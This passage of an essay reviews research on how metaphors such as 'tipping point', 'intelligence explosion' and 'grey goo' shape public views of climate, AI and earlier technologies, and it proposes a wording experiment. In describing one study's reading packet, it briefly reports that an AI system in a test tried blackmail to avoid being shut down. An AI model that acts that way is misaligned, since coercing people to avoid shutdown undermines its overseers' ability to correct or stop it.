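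It is reasonable to worry that warnings about thresholds and runaway growth make people fatalistic, but there is little evidence that they do. The experiments found no such effect after a single reading, and they could not show whether years of such warnings would have one.

### Should scientists drop the term?

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that climate researchers should use more specific language, because "tipping point" lumps together changes that behave quite differently. The loss of an ice sheet reinforces itself and is irreversible, but it is not abrupt by human standards. Arctic summer sea ice was the first tipping point climate scientists proposed, but it now seems to shrink in proportion to the warming, and the loss appears reversible. Other researchers have applied the term to migration, electric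 cars and food waste.

Both sides of the argument over fossil fuels use the term "tipping point". In December 2023 the head of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, warned that pressure against fossil fuels might reach "a tipping point with irreversible consequences".

The word "point" also suggests a precision that nobody has. One review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic currents that help warm northern Europe between 1.4 and 8.0 °C of warming. In some climate models, the currents collapse in one run and survive in another with identical emissions, so there may be no single threshold. Yet journalists and some scientists write about "the 1.5 °C tipping point", confusing a target that governments negotiated with a property of the climate.

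Kopp and colleagues fear that if the world passes 1.5 °C of warming and nothing dramatic follows, some people will already have given up and others may stop believing scientists. They present both outcomes as hypotheses for researchers to test.

They also doubt that tipping points lead to new policies. Governments tend to act after disasters that everyone can see, as New York did after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and a tipping point is not that kind of event. Kopp told the environmental news site Grist that nobody will ever stand up and announce, "Today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing."

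Instead of "tipping point", Kopp and colleagues suggest that scientists name the feature they mean, whether abruptness, irreversibility or self-reinforcement. For the public they recommend "potential surprises", and for planners "unknown-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes. The second phrase separates a risk that experts know to be unlikely from one whose likelihood they cannot estimate, a distinction that "tipping point" obscures. It would also suit an intelligence explosion, though campaigners seem unlikely to use it.

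Lenton replied, also in Grist, that tipping points are real and well established, and that readers of the critique might wrongly conclude that they don't exist. In his experience, the term helps people understand the risk. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) had already given a reason in *Climate tipping points* to keep tipping points central to policy, whatever their effect on the public. Some economic models had recommended letting the world warm by 3 °C, partly because they treated tipping points as very improbable. If tipping points are likelier than that, the same kind of model supports a limit of 1.5 °C. On this argument, a milder name could lead people to leave tipping points out of the calculation.

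Lenton's claims about the climate are well supported. His evidence about the public is limited to personal experience and the very small effect found in Norway, and Kopp and colleagues have equally little evidence that the term does harm.

Other defenders have tried to repair the term. Global Tipping Points, a research project based at the University of Exeter, pairs its warnings with "positive" tipping points, such as the moment after which clean technology spreads by itself. *To tip or not to tip*, a preprint by Börner and Dijkstra (2026), proposes replacing "tipping point" with "tipping event", defined as a lasting, disproportionate change driven by a self-amplifying process. They want a definition that scientists can check against data. Their cautionary example is catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that became fashionable in the 1970s as an explanation for sudden changes in fields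 from economics to linguistics. Its users applied it loosely and could rarely test it, and it fell out of favour.

Börner and Dijkstra also correct the common belief that a system tips as soon as it crosses a threshold. It may tip long afterwards, or not at all if it returns in time. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025) make the same argument about temporary overshoots in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*: whether a system tips depends on how long the overshoot lasts. So even in climate science, where thresholds are best studied, crossing one is not always irreversible. Someone who says that humanity is past AI's event horizon needs separate evidence that it cannot go back.

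### Why people underestimate compounding

Another difficulty with warnings about runaway growth is that most people underestimate such growth. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. If a thousand people have a disease and cases grow by 26 percent a day, there will be about a million cases after 30 days. If precautions cut the growth to 9 percent a day, there will be about 13,000. Few people come close to these figures without a calculator.

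In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria reported that people underestimate exponential growth. They showed participants the start of a growing series, as numbers or a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Faster growth led to larger errors. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing processes improved the answers.

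The pandemic gave researchers a reason to try again. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies with Americans in late March 2020, while the virus was spreading rapidly in the United States. In the first, participants thought the recent growth in cases had been much closer to linear than it was, and conservatives made this mistake more than liberals. In the other two, the researchers prompted some participants to avoid the mistake, and those participants gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and supported social distancing more.

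This does not necessarily contradict the 1975 finding that explanations do not help, because the two teams set different standards. Wagenaar and Sagaria tested whether people could extrapolate accurately, but support for precautions can increase as soon as people raise their estimates, even if those estimates are still too low.

The choice of units matters too. In another experiment from 2020, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele asked people how many infections a set of precautions would prevent. Most guessed far too low, but they did better when told how many days cases took to double than when told the daily growth rate. When the question was how much time the precautions would gain, the typical answer was correct.

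A lesson about growth changed people's views on the pandemic, but a steeper graph did not change their views about the climate. One plausible reason is that the virus was already spreading in the participants' own country and social distancing was an obvious way to slow it. The climate graph had no dates and illustrated a problem that participants already took seriously.

### From ice sheets to AI

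In the climate experiments, people could accept that a change would be abrupt without feeling that it was more dangerous. This applies fairly directly to AI, where a reader could come to believe that progress will be explosive and still be no more worried than before.

AI differs from climate in other ways. Most participants in the climate experiments already had settled views, which left warnings little room to change them. Fewer people have firm opinions about AI, so a warning might shift opinion further, and a reassuring message the next day might shift it back. Climate scientists can also support their warnings with measurements of ice and ocean currents and with the physics that governs them, although their estimates still span wide ranges. Warnings about runaway AI have much less evidence and theory to support them, and listeners may reasonably give them less weight, especially if they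 come from a company that is raising money.

The danger of fatalism could be greater with AI. The article about cliffs and minefields mentioned efficient cars, solar power and a national target for emissions, all of which readers would have recognised. "We are past the event horizon" mentions no remedy and nobody who could apply one. If the result about people acting holds for AI, a warning should leave readers more hopeful when it also includes who could slow the process down and how. This is a guess from a single experiment on another subject, but following it would take a writer little effort.

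False alarms may also weaken later warnings. If executives announce that the singularity has arrived and most people's daily lives don't change, people may pay less attention to the next announcement, even if it has stronger evidence behind it.

Exponential growth bias probably affects how people think about AI, since many of the trends compound. If the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every six months, it will be 64 times as long after three years. Someone who adds the first six months' gain every six months will expect it to be 7 times as long. Describing the growth as an "explosion" does not help that person find the right number, but telling them the doubling time might.

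But teaching people to extrapolate a curve is only useful if the curve continues. In March 2020, epidemiologists knew roughly how fast cases were doubling and could be confident that, without precautions, the growth would continue for some weeks. AI forecasters have less reason to be confident that a trend will continue. The forecasts of task length that Naam checked against company data were more than thirty times too high, and a reader who understood exponential growth perfectly would have been just as wrong.

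## What has been tested about the wording of AI risk?

Americans rarely compare AI to anything from physics when asked what it is like. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about a thousand people a month between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. They discarded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, leaving 11,790. Software sorted most of these by meaning into 50 clusters, and the researchers merged the clusters by hand into 20 groups.

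The largest groups compared AI to a tool such as a calculator (10 percent), a brain (10 percent), a search engine (9 percent), an assistant (8 percent) and a robot (8 percent). Smaller groups compared it to a genie (4 percent), a child (4 percent), a god (1 percent) and a thief (0.5 percent).

None of the 20 groups comes from physics or mathematics, though a few individual answers use physical images. One person wrote only "like a black hole", which the researchers filed under unexplored realms, along with oceans and jungles. Another compared AI to a tsunami because it "hit suddenly and spread out fast". A third called it a runaway train and added that "we can't stop it at this point". Few people in this survey described AI as sudden or unstoppable. About a tenth of the answers fitted no group, and these may include a few more physical images.

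The wording of the question partly explains the result. Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for "how AI works", which encourages people to compare AI with a product they already use, whereas "explosion" and "takeoff" describe where the technology is going. The survey also ended before company executives began announcing the singularity. Although the researchers describe their sample as nationally representative, only 2.7 percent of the first month's participants were 65 or older, compared with about a fifth of American adults.

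Over the period, people compared AI more often with teachers, friends and assistants, and less often with computers and search engines. The share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34 percent, and their average warmth rose by 41 percent. Language models produced these scores and made some odd mistakes, such as rating "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm. The trend in the types of comparison is easier to trust because people checked those groupings by hand.

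Metaphors were also somewhat related to trust in AI. People's age, sex, race and use of AI, together with the date of the survey, explained 12 percent of the variation in their trust. The group their metaphor belonged to explained another 3 percent, and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness another 6. People who called AI a thief trusted it much less than others did, but there were only 57 of them, and Cheng and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the metaphor or the distrust came first.

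### Changing the words

An early experiment on wording was part of a survey that GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, published in 2019. The survey asked Americans whether the technology needed careful management, calling it "AI" for some people, "AI and robots" for some and "robots" for others. The term made no difference to their answers.

Markus Langer and colleagues found more of an effect in 2022. In two experiments, with 397 and 622 people, they described the same kind of decision-making system as an "algorithm", a "computer program", "artificial intelligence" or one of several other terms. The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. The two results are compatible, because a name can change people's idea of a machine without changing their view that someone should oversee it. Both studies were done before ChatGPT, when most people had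 little experience of AI to weigh against the term used.

The most thorough recent test is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which tested the common criticism that words such as "think" and "decide" mislead the public about AI. Hou and colleagues edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, into two versions each. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Each participant read seven or eight pages and answered questions about AI before and after.

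The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI and views on its effect on society, the data favoured no effect. The result for the thirteenth, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

With about 360 people reading each wording, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, but not one of 0.04, the average effect of metaphorical words in political messages. Hou and colleagues also excluded people who failed a reading test, which removed 25 people from one version and 38 from the other in the language-model groups. Excluding people based on a test of what they read can make randomly assigned groups less comparable, but this imbalance is probably too small to matter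 much.

A fifth group of 97 people read three alarming texts, which Hou and colleagues called the Doomsday packet. The texts warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, retold how a Soviet naval officer vetoed firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962, and reported that in a test, an AI system had tried blackmail to avoid being shut down. Afterwards, they thought much worse of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not.

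They also had less confidence in safety testing, but this finding is weaker because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. The evidence on loss of control was inconclusive, even though two of the three texts were largely about AI escaping control.

Researchers have rarely given people a nuclear comparison and measured their views of AI, as they did with this packet. The results can't show what effect the comparison had, because the same people also read about blackmail and about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, leaving Google to warn about AI. A second packet with the same reports but no mention of nuclear weapons would have let the researchers separate the effect of the comparison from that of the reports.

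### Changing the story

Other researchers have varied which risks people read about. Critics of extinction warnings often argue that they distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups differed in content more than in tone.

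The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rise was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points. That result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. It rose slightly in the first experiment. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, as the critics would predict. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where people in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

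This is good evidence that one set of headlines does not make individuals care less about bias or job losses. But the critics' argument is partly about agendas, and discussion of extinction could crowd out other subjects in parliaments and on front pages without changing anyone's ratings.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants saw the messages in sets of four and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants, and those about existential risk came last. The subject of a message mattered more than the technique used to present it.

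Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Their data only partly support this. People are not always good judges of what persuades them, and a ranking shows only which message did worst, so the extinction messages may still have persuaded some readers. The test also had no control group and did not measure whether any message changed anyone's views.

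They blame the poor result on fear of death, people's difficulty with exponential growth, and the lack of any personal experience of an AI takeover. The survey tested none of these explanations, though each is plausible.

The experiment closest to a test of "takeoff" varied the date in a forecast about AI. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of their 2,440 American participants that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026. Others read 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which gives the abstract of their article, reading any forecast made people more concerned about unemployment, but an earlier date did not generally make them more concerned than a later one. None of the forecasts changed support for retraining, a universal basic income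 or limits on automation.

Of the three AI arrival dates tested, only 2060 significantly raised people's worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest, in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), that a distant date may have seemed more believable. If so, a warning of an imminent explosion could be less credible, which would offset its added urgency. But the experiment varied only when AI would arrive, while "takeoff" refers to how long AI takes to pass from human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff could be slow or fast whether it began next year or in 2060.

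### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read "singularity", "intelligence explosion", "event horizon" or "takeoff" in a text about AI and compared them with people who read the same text in plain words. An unpublished or little-known experiment may have done so. Hou and colleagues noted in 2026 that few controlled experiments had examined how any kind of language affects people's views of AI.

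FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a test of two metaphors for AI bias with 1,557 Americans. One, "amplify", comes from sound equipment, and the other compares AI to something that shreds data and tapes the pieces back together. The institute compared people who read each metaphor with a group that read nothing. But the texts with metaphors also explained that biased data lead to biased results, which can cause harm. Two other groups read a plain definition of AI without those claims. No group read the same claims without a metaphor, so any difference could come from the information rather than the metaphor.

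A better test would separate the metaphor from the claims it suggests. For "intelligence explosion", four versions of one short news article would do, identical except for this passage:

| Group | What the article says |
|---|---|
| Plain | AI is helping to build better AI, which may lead to a very rapid rise in machine intelligence. |
| Metaphor | AI is helping to build better AI, which may lead to an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in machine intelligence. |
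| Plain, with the claim | The plain version, and then: Once this begins, people may be unable to stop it. |
| Metaphor, with the claim | The metaphor version, and then: Once this begins, people may be unable to stop it. |

The first two groups differ only in the metaphor. If readers infer from "explosion" that nobody can stop the process, the second group should answer somewhat like the third. The metaphor should then add little in the fourth group, where the article already says that nobody can stop it. If the word simply sounds frightening, it should raise concern in the fourth group too.

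The number of people depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each of two equal groups needs about 15.7/d² people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. The averages from the meta-analysis of political metaphors give these figures:

| Assumed effect | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphorical words only | 0.04 | about 9,800 |
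| All metaphors | 0.11 | about 1,300 |
| Whole message built on a metaphor | 0.22 | about 325 |

Comparing only the first two versions of the article would therefore require nearly 20,000 people, almost twice as many as in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined. Showing that the word's effect disappears once the article makes the claim openly would require about 19,600 people in each of the four groups, because the difference between two small effects is harder to measure than either effect alone.

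Testing an article built entirely on the image, with a fuse, a spark and a blast, seems to require far fewer participants. But the figure of 0.22 partly reflects differences in information, so 1,300 people per group would be safer for a test that holds the facts constant.

The outcome a study measures matters just as much. In the meta-analysis, metaphorical words changed beliefs far more than attitudes (0.27 against 0.03), so a test of beliefs needs about 215 people per group and a test of attitudes about 17,400. A study with 300 people per group might well find that "explosion" makes AI seem more dangerous, but if it found no change in support for regulation, that would be very weak evidence that the word has no effect on support.

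Researchers should also ask readers separate questions about how fast AI will improve, whether people could stop it, whether they could undo the results, and how bad the results would be. "Takeoff" should mainly affect answers about speed, and "event horizon", used for a point of no return, should mainly affect answers about undoing the results. If every metaphor raises every rating by a similar amount, readers are probably responding to a general tone of alarm rather than to the image.

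Researchers could measure how a metaphor affects support for policy by reusing questions from *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). In one of its 2023 surveys, 64.4 percent of Americans supported a ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans, and 62.9 percent supported a ban on general AI smarter than humans. Both figures leave room for a metaphor to increase support. The questions should also cover milder measures, such as monitoring and temporary pauses, since a reader who pictures an explosion may see no use in them. To check for fatalism, researchers could adapt FrameWorks Institute's questions about whether government, companies and society can reduce bias in AI.

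Some readers won't know what an event horizon is, and the metaphor can hardly make them think of features of black holes they have never heard of. The survey should therefore end with a question about what the phrase meant. It should also use several articles, since a result from one may depend on its text.

All this is affordable. The FrameWorks Institute paid people $2.50 each for a short pilot survey, and at that rate 20,000 participants would cost $50,000, plus the survey company's fees. Asking people for their views a week beforehand would cut the number needed by about half if their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7. The researchers could then survey participants again after a month to see whether any effect had lasted, and show some of them a reassuring phrase such as "gentle singularity" in between.

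The United States Congress has too few members for the experiment to detect an average-sized effect on them, whatever its budget. Even if all 535 voting members took part, with half reading each version, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.24 standard deviations or more, which is six times the average effect of metaphorical words.

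## What did such language do in earlier debates about technology?

Experiments on wording measure what people think minutes after reading a text. Debates about older technologies can be followed for much longer. People argued for years about nuclear power, nanotechnology, the internet and geoengineering in borrowed language, and it is now clear what governments did afterwards. But nobody assigned the language at random, so in most of these cases something other than the wording could explain their decisions.

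### Nuclear power and the "runaway" frame

In 1989 the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published the most thorough study of this kind. They followed American coverage of nuclear power from 1945 to the aftermath of Chernobyl and sorted it into "packages". A package, which is close to what Entman calls a frame, has a central idea about what is at stake and a stock of metaphors, slogans, historical examples and pictures that bring the idea to mind.

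In the "progress" package, nuclear power was a test of society's commitment to technology and economic growth. In the "runaway" package, people had released a force they could no longer control, and the usual images were a genie out of its bottle, Frankenstein's monster and a time bomb. In the "public accountability" package, the industry put profit before safety and was accountable to nobody. Another package was Lovins's "soft paths".

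Gamson and Modigliani sampled coverage from moments when events forced journalists to comment, such as the bombing of Hiroshima and the accident at Three Mile Island. They collected television news, magazine stories, cartoons and opinion columns, and coders noted which package each image or argument belonged to. They then compared how visible each package was at each moment with opinion polls. Because they treated a metaphor as one sign of a package among several, their method can't separate the effect of the word "genie" from the effect of the argument around it.

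For about twenty-five years, public discussion presented nuclear power almost entirely as "progress". In 1956, Disney published a children's book about "our friend the atom". Yet frightening images of nuclear science were already old by then. The IAEA Bulletin (1991) recounts that journalists and science-fiction authors had turned Faust and Frankenstein into a careless nuclear experimenter who endangered everybody as well as himself. Americans had these images available for decades but mostly supported reactors anyway.

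In October 1966, some of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit, and the news media hardly noticed. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, it dominated the news for days. Gamson and Modigliani thought the packages explained some of the difference, because journalists had no familiar anti-nuclear story to fit an accident into in 1966 but had several by 1979. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a fictional meltdown in California, had opened 12 days before the Three Mile Island accident. An essay on public acceptance of nuclear power, published by the American Physical Society, said the accident made the film "appear prophetic".

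The comparison is suggestive, but the accidents differed in other ways. Three Mile Island was a longer and much more public emergency, in which the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children to leave the area.

Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how "public accountability" and "runaway" became the main ways of interpreting the Three Mile Island accident. *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare", and reporters looked for construction flaws and bad management at other plants. But according to the *Los Angeles Times* (1994), the accident killed nobody, an independent review found no convincing evidence of extra cancers in the following six years, and residents probably ran a greater risk by driving away than by staying. The British journalist Henry Fairlie, quoted in the article, thought the safety system had worked and blamed scare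 coverage for stalling American nuclear power.

Fairlie's explanation assumes that media descriptions turned people against nuclear power. The timing fits, since polls from the mid-1970s typically found about two supporters of new reactors for every opponent, and opponents were ahead by the early 1980s. But Gamson and Modigliani thought journalists and the public influenced each other, and did not claim that the coverage caused the change. The sociologist Alan Mazur offered a simpler account, also quoted in the Los Angeles Times, in which opposition to a risky technology rises and falls with the amount of reporting. If he is right, a reassuring story about a reactor may reduce support nearly as much as an alarming one.

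Money is the strongest rival explanation for the American nuclear industry's decline. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, and orders had collapsed well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. On the Media's *Yes Nukes* makes the accident sound like the cause of the long gap that followed, by introducing a 2007 application to build two reactors in Texas as the nation's first since 1979, "since Three Mile Island". *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) argues that changes in financial and energy markets weakened the industry first, and that the industry's political defence of itself then provoked the protests. France had a state-owned utility and very little oil, gas or coal of its own. The French heard the same news from Pennsylvania and kept building reactors until they got about three-quarters of their electricity from them.

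*Three Mile Island*, a history of the crisis, calls the accident the single most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. The new rules dealt with operator training, control-room design and emergency planning, because investigators had found failures in those areas. Someone who believed that the genie was out of the bottle would be unlikely to propose better operator training. So regulators seem to have followed the findings about the accident more than the "runaway" image, although public alarm probably helped them act quickly.

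Chernobyl's effect is harder to interpret. Big Think argues that the 1986 disaster strengthened the "runaway" and "public accountability" frames, though supporters of nuclear power could reply that the Soviet reactor lacked the strong containment building that American reactors have. The historian Spencer Weart, interviewed in Physics World's *Nuclear fear revisited*, concluded from polls and media analyses that nuclear fear declined after 1986. He attributed the decline partly to the ending of the cold war, since much of the fear of reactors had been displaced fear of nuclear war, and partly to the disaster itself, which had silenced utopian claims for nuclear power. Both accounts could be right, since journalists can keep using a frame after their readers have lost interest.

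*From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis, applied the sociologists' method to opponents of nuclear power instead of the media. It found that packages such as "Pandora's Box" and "Devil's Bargain" followed one another over 34 years. It concluded that anti-nuclear rhetoric extends beyond what the media report, so it too warns against relying on news coverage alone.

More recently, supporters have presented nuclear power as a way to limit climate change. In a doctoral dissertation, Ainsworth (2026) asks how people came to see the same technology as both an unacceptable hazard and an energy solution. *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (National Academies, 2023) still ranked public opposition among the most prominent obstacles to new plants. But the frame that seemed to have settled the matter in 1979 had not done so permanently. Gallup found that 61 percent of Americans favoured nuclear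 energy in 2025, up from 44 percent in 2016.

### Nanotechnology and "grey goo"

Nanotechnology means building things from parts a few billionths of a metre across. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined a tiny machine that could copy itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion machines. In less than two days, Drexler calculated, they would outweigh the earth, if they hadn't run out of raw materials long before. The science writer Philip Ball compares the process to bacteria multiplying in an infection, except that these machines would take living things apart to make more of themselves. Drexler called this the "gray goo problem", though he noted that the machines need not be grey or gooey.

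Drexler meant this as a caution. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought it to a much larger audience in *Wired*. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products might copy themselves, and that people should give up some lines of research. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* depicted a swarm of tiny robots that kills people.

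In 2003 newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology. A member of the Royal Society's working group on the subject recalled in Physics World that the prince's intervention "led to banner headlines" about robots turning the planet into grey goo. The science writer Roger Highfield found it depressing that the heir to the throne had listened to such ideas. But in 2004 the prince wrote that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe in the scenario. Headline writers had supplied the metaphor, while he was worried about something closer to the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug that doctors thought safe harmed thousands of babies.

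The British government had by then asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004) alleged that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants in a workshop for the inquiry thought self-replicating robots were probably physically impossible, but that some experts there wanted more work on the dangers of nanotubes and other very small particles. Instead of declaring nanotechnology safe, the Royal Society's final report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), called for research into how such particles affect health and the environment, and for rules to limit exposure to them.

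The inquiry also commissioned a survey of about a thousand British adults. Only 29 percent said they had heard of nanotechnology, and 19 percent could offer any definition. Of those who could, 68 percent thought it would improve life and 4 percent thought it would make life worse. Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie surveyed 1,536 Americans in 2004 and found that more than 80 percent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Respondents chose the most important risk to avoid from a list that included the uncontrolled spread of self-replicating robots, and they most often picked the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices.

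Despite the headlines, grey goo did not frighten the public much, since many people had never heard of nanotechnology. It had more influence on Congress, whose 2003 nanotechnology law ordered a study of responsible development. The study's list of subjects began with "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices", followed by their release into the natural environment. This is fairly good evidence that grey goo helped set the agenda, though no regulation of replicators followed. Almost nobody would have put machines that did not exist at the top of such a list without Drexler's scenario and the publicity it received.

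Drexler (2004) backed away from the image the same summer in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, calling the scenario "an obsolete distraction". He and Chris Phoenix had published a paper arguing that factories whose machines do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering needed for a runaway replicator. Unlike many people at the Royal Society's workshop, he still thought runaway replication was physically possible, but he worried more about weapons that people would build on purpose.

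Drexler also said he would have given grey goo a less "appealingly alliterative" name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which would have been unlikely to make headlines. He would also have described nanotechnology earlier as a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet. His main complaint was about scientists rather than the public. Researchers in neighbouring fields denied that his original ideas were possible at all because they wanted to escape the association with grey goo. Those ideas were his life's work, so he had a stake in defending them, but the surveys support him to the extent that most of the public was not paying attention.

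The duller analogy with asbestos may have been more useful than "grey goo" because it suggested an experiment and "grey goo" did not. Maas notes in a review for the Institute for Law & AI that comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms significantly influenced the early debate about nanotechnology. Asbestos is dangerous partly because its fibres are long, thin and durable, and researchers could check whether carbon nanotubes shared the problem. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation like that from asbestos, but short or tangled ones did not.

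### The internet as a road, a place and a newspaper

Evidence about internet metaphors comes mostly from lawyers reading laws and court judgments, and nobody has measured the metaphors' effects as Gamson and Modigliani tried to do for nuclear power. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Maas quotes, describes what the internet's rival names suggest. A "World Wide Web" sounds like something that grew by itself and is beyond regulation. An "information superhighway" implies speed, commerce, and public money with federal rules attached. "Cyberspace" can be a new frontier, or one more territory subject to property law and government.

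"Information superhighway" was the Clinton administration's favourite term in the early 1990s, and Al Gore was its best-known promoter. The phrase helped politicians explain why the internet mattered, but it didn't determine who would build, run or pay for the network. The federal government had paid for most of the interstate roads, but it closed the internet's publicly funded backbone in 1995 and left the traffic to private companies. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 relied on competition between those companies.

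The novelist William Gibson coined "cyberspace" in the early 1980s and later called it evocative but "essentially meaningless", though lawyers gave it a meaning. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down most of a law against indecent material online. The government had compared the internet to broadcasting, which American law lets officials regulate more closely than print. The court rejected the comparison because the internet had no shortage of frequencies and did not enter homes uninvited as radio and television did. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned about the internet as a place. She treated the law as an attempt to create "adult zones", like a town's zoning of adult shops, and concluded that most of cyberspace did not yet have doors where anyone could check ages.

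O'Connor wrote down the steps of her reasoning, so it is unusually direct evidence that a metaphor was used in reaching a decision. It is weaker evidence that the metaphor changed the result, because she and the majority agreed about most of the law even though only she relied on the zoning metaphor.

The same difficulty affects another of Maas's examples. In the 2000s, American courts compared search engines to newspaper editorials, and so treated a company's choice of results as protected speech. In one such case in 2007, a man sued Google for refusing his advertisements. The judge cited the right of newspapers to decide what they print, but also relied on a federal statute that protects websites when they decide what to carry, so Google would probably have won without the newspaper comparison.

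The largest institutional change attributed partly to such language is the creation of US Cyber Command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises Maas as arguing that "cyberspace" helped to justify the command by placing the internet alongside land, sea, air and space as a domain of conflict. The Pentagon did describe the internet this way, and a military that has a command for each place where it fights will easily see the need for another. But in 2008 a flash drive had carried malicious software into classified military networks. The deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, later called the response to that breach a turning point in American cyberdefence. Robert Gates ordered the new command in 2009. The Pentagon would surely have reorganised its defences after such a breach even without the word. The metaphor more plausibly affected the form of the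 reorganisation, which was a military command with a mission to fight rather than, for example, a larger civilian agency.

Comparing countries might settle this, but many other armed forces adopted the term "cyberspace" along with the idea of a cyber command. A researcher would need a government that faced the same attacks but thought of computer networks differently, for example as plumbing.

### Geoengineering as a volcano and a tree

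Geoengineering means deliberately altering the planet on a large scale to counteract climate change. One proposal is to remove carbon dioxide from the air with chemicals, using machines that scientists often call "artificial trees." Another is to cool the earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which scientists often compare to a volcano.

In a British public consultation in 2010, the organisers repeatedly called carbon-removing machines "artificial trees" and described the particles as "no different to a volcano". Participants came to prefer the technologies that seemed more natural, and support for the machines rose during the discussions. Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Like artificial trees?*, had reason to suspect that the organisers' comparisons had produced this preference.

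The two psychologists tested the idea with 412 British adults in the summer of 2013. Everyone read a factsheet that described geoengineering as uncertain and risky and ended with a quotation from an invented expert. For half the participants, the expert described a machine that acts like a tree by "breathing in" carbon dioxide, and spoke of imitating a volcano. For the rest, he spoke of "large industrial machinery" and of injecting particles. Participants then rated their support for geoengineering on a five-point scale and answered five other questions.

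People who read about trees and volcanoes gave slightly more favourable answers to all six questions. On the main question, support for geoengineering, the difference was about 0.2 standard deviations and statistically significant, but the wording explained only about 1 percent of the variation in answers. Corner and Pidgeon found no significant effect when they tested the three general questions together.

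The best predictors of support, far better than the wording, were whether people thought geoengineering was natural and whether they thought it wrong to manipulate nature. Once the analysis included these views, the effect of the wording was no longer significant. The comparison with trees may still have increased support by making the technology seem more natural, since participants answered the questions about nature after reading the factsheet. But the effect may also have been a chance result that disappeared when the researchers added better predictors, and the analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

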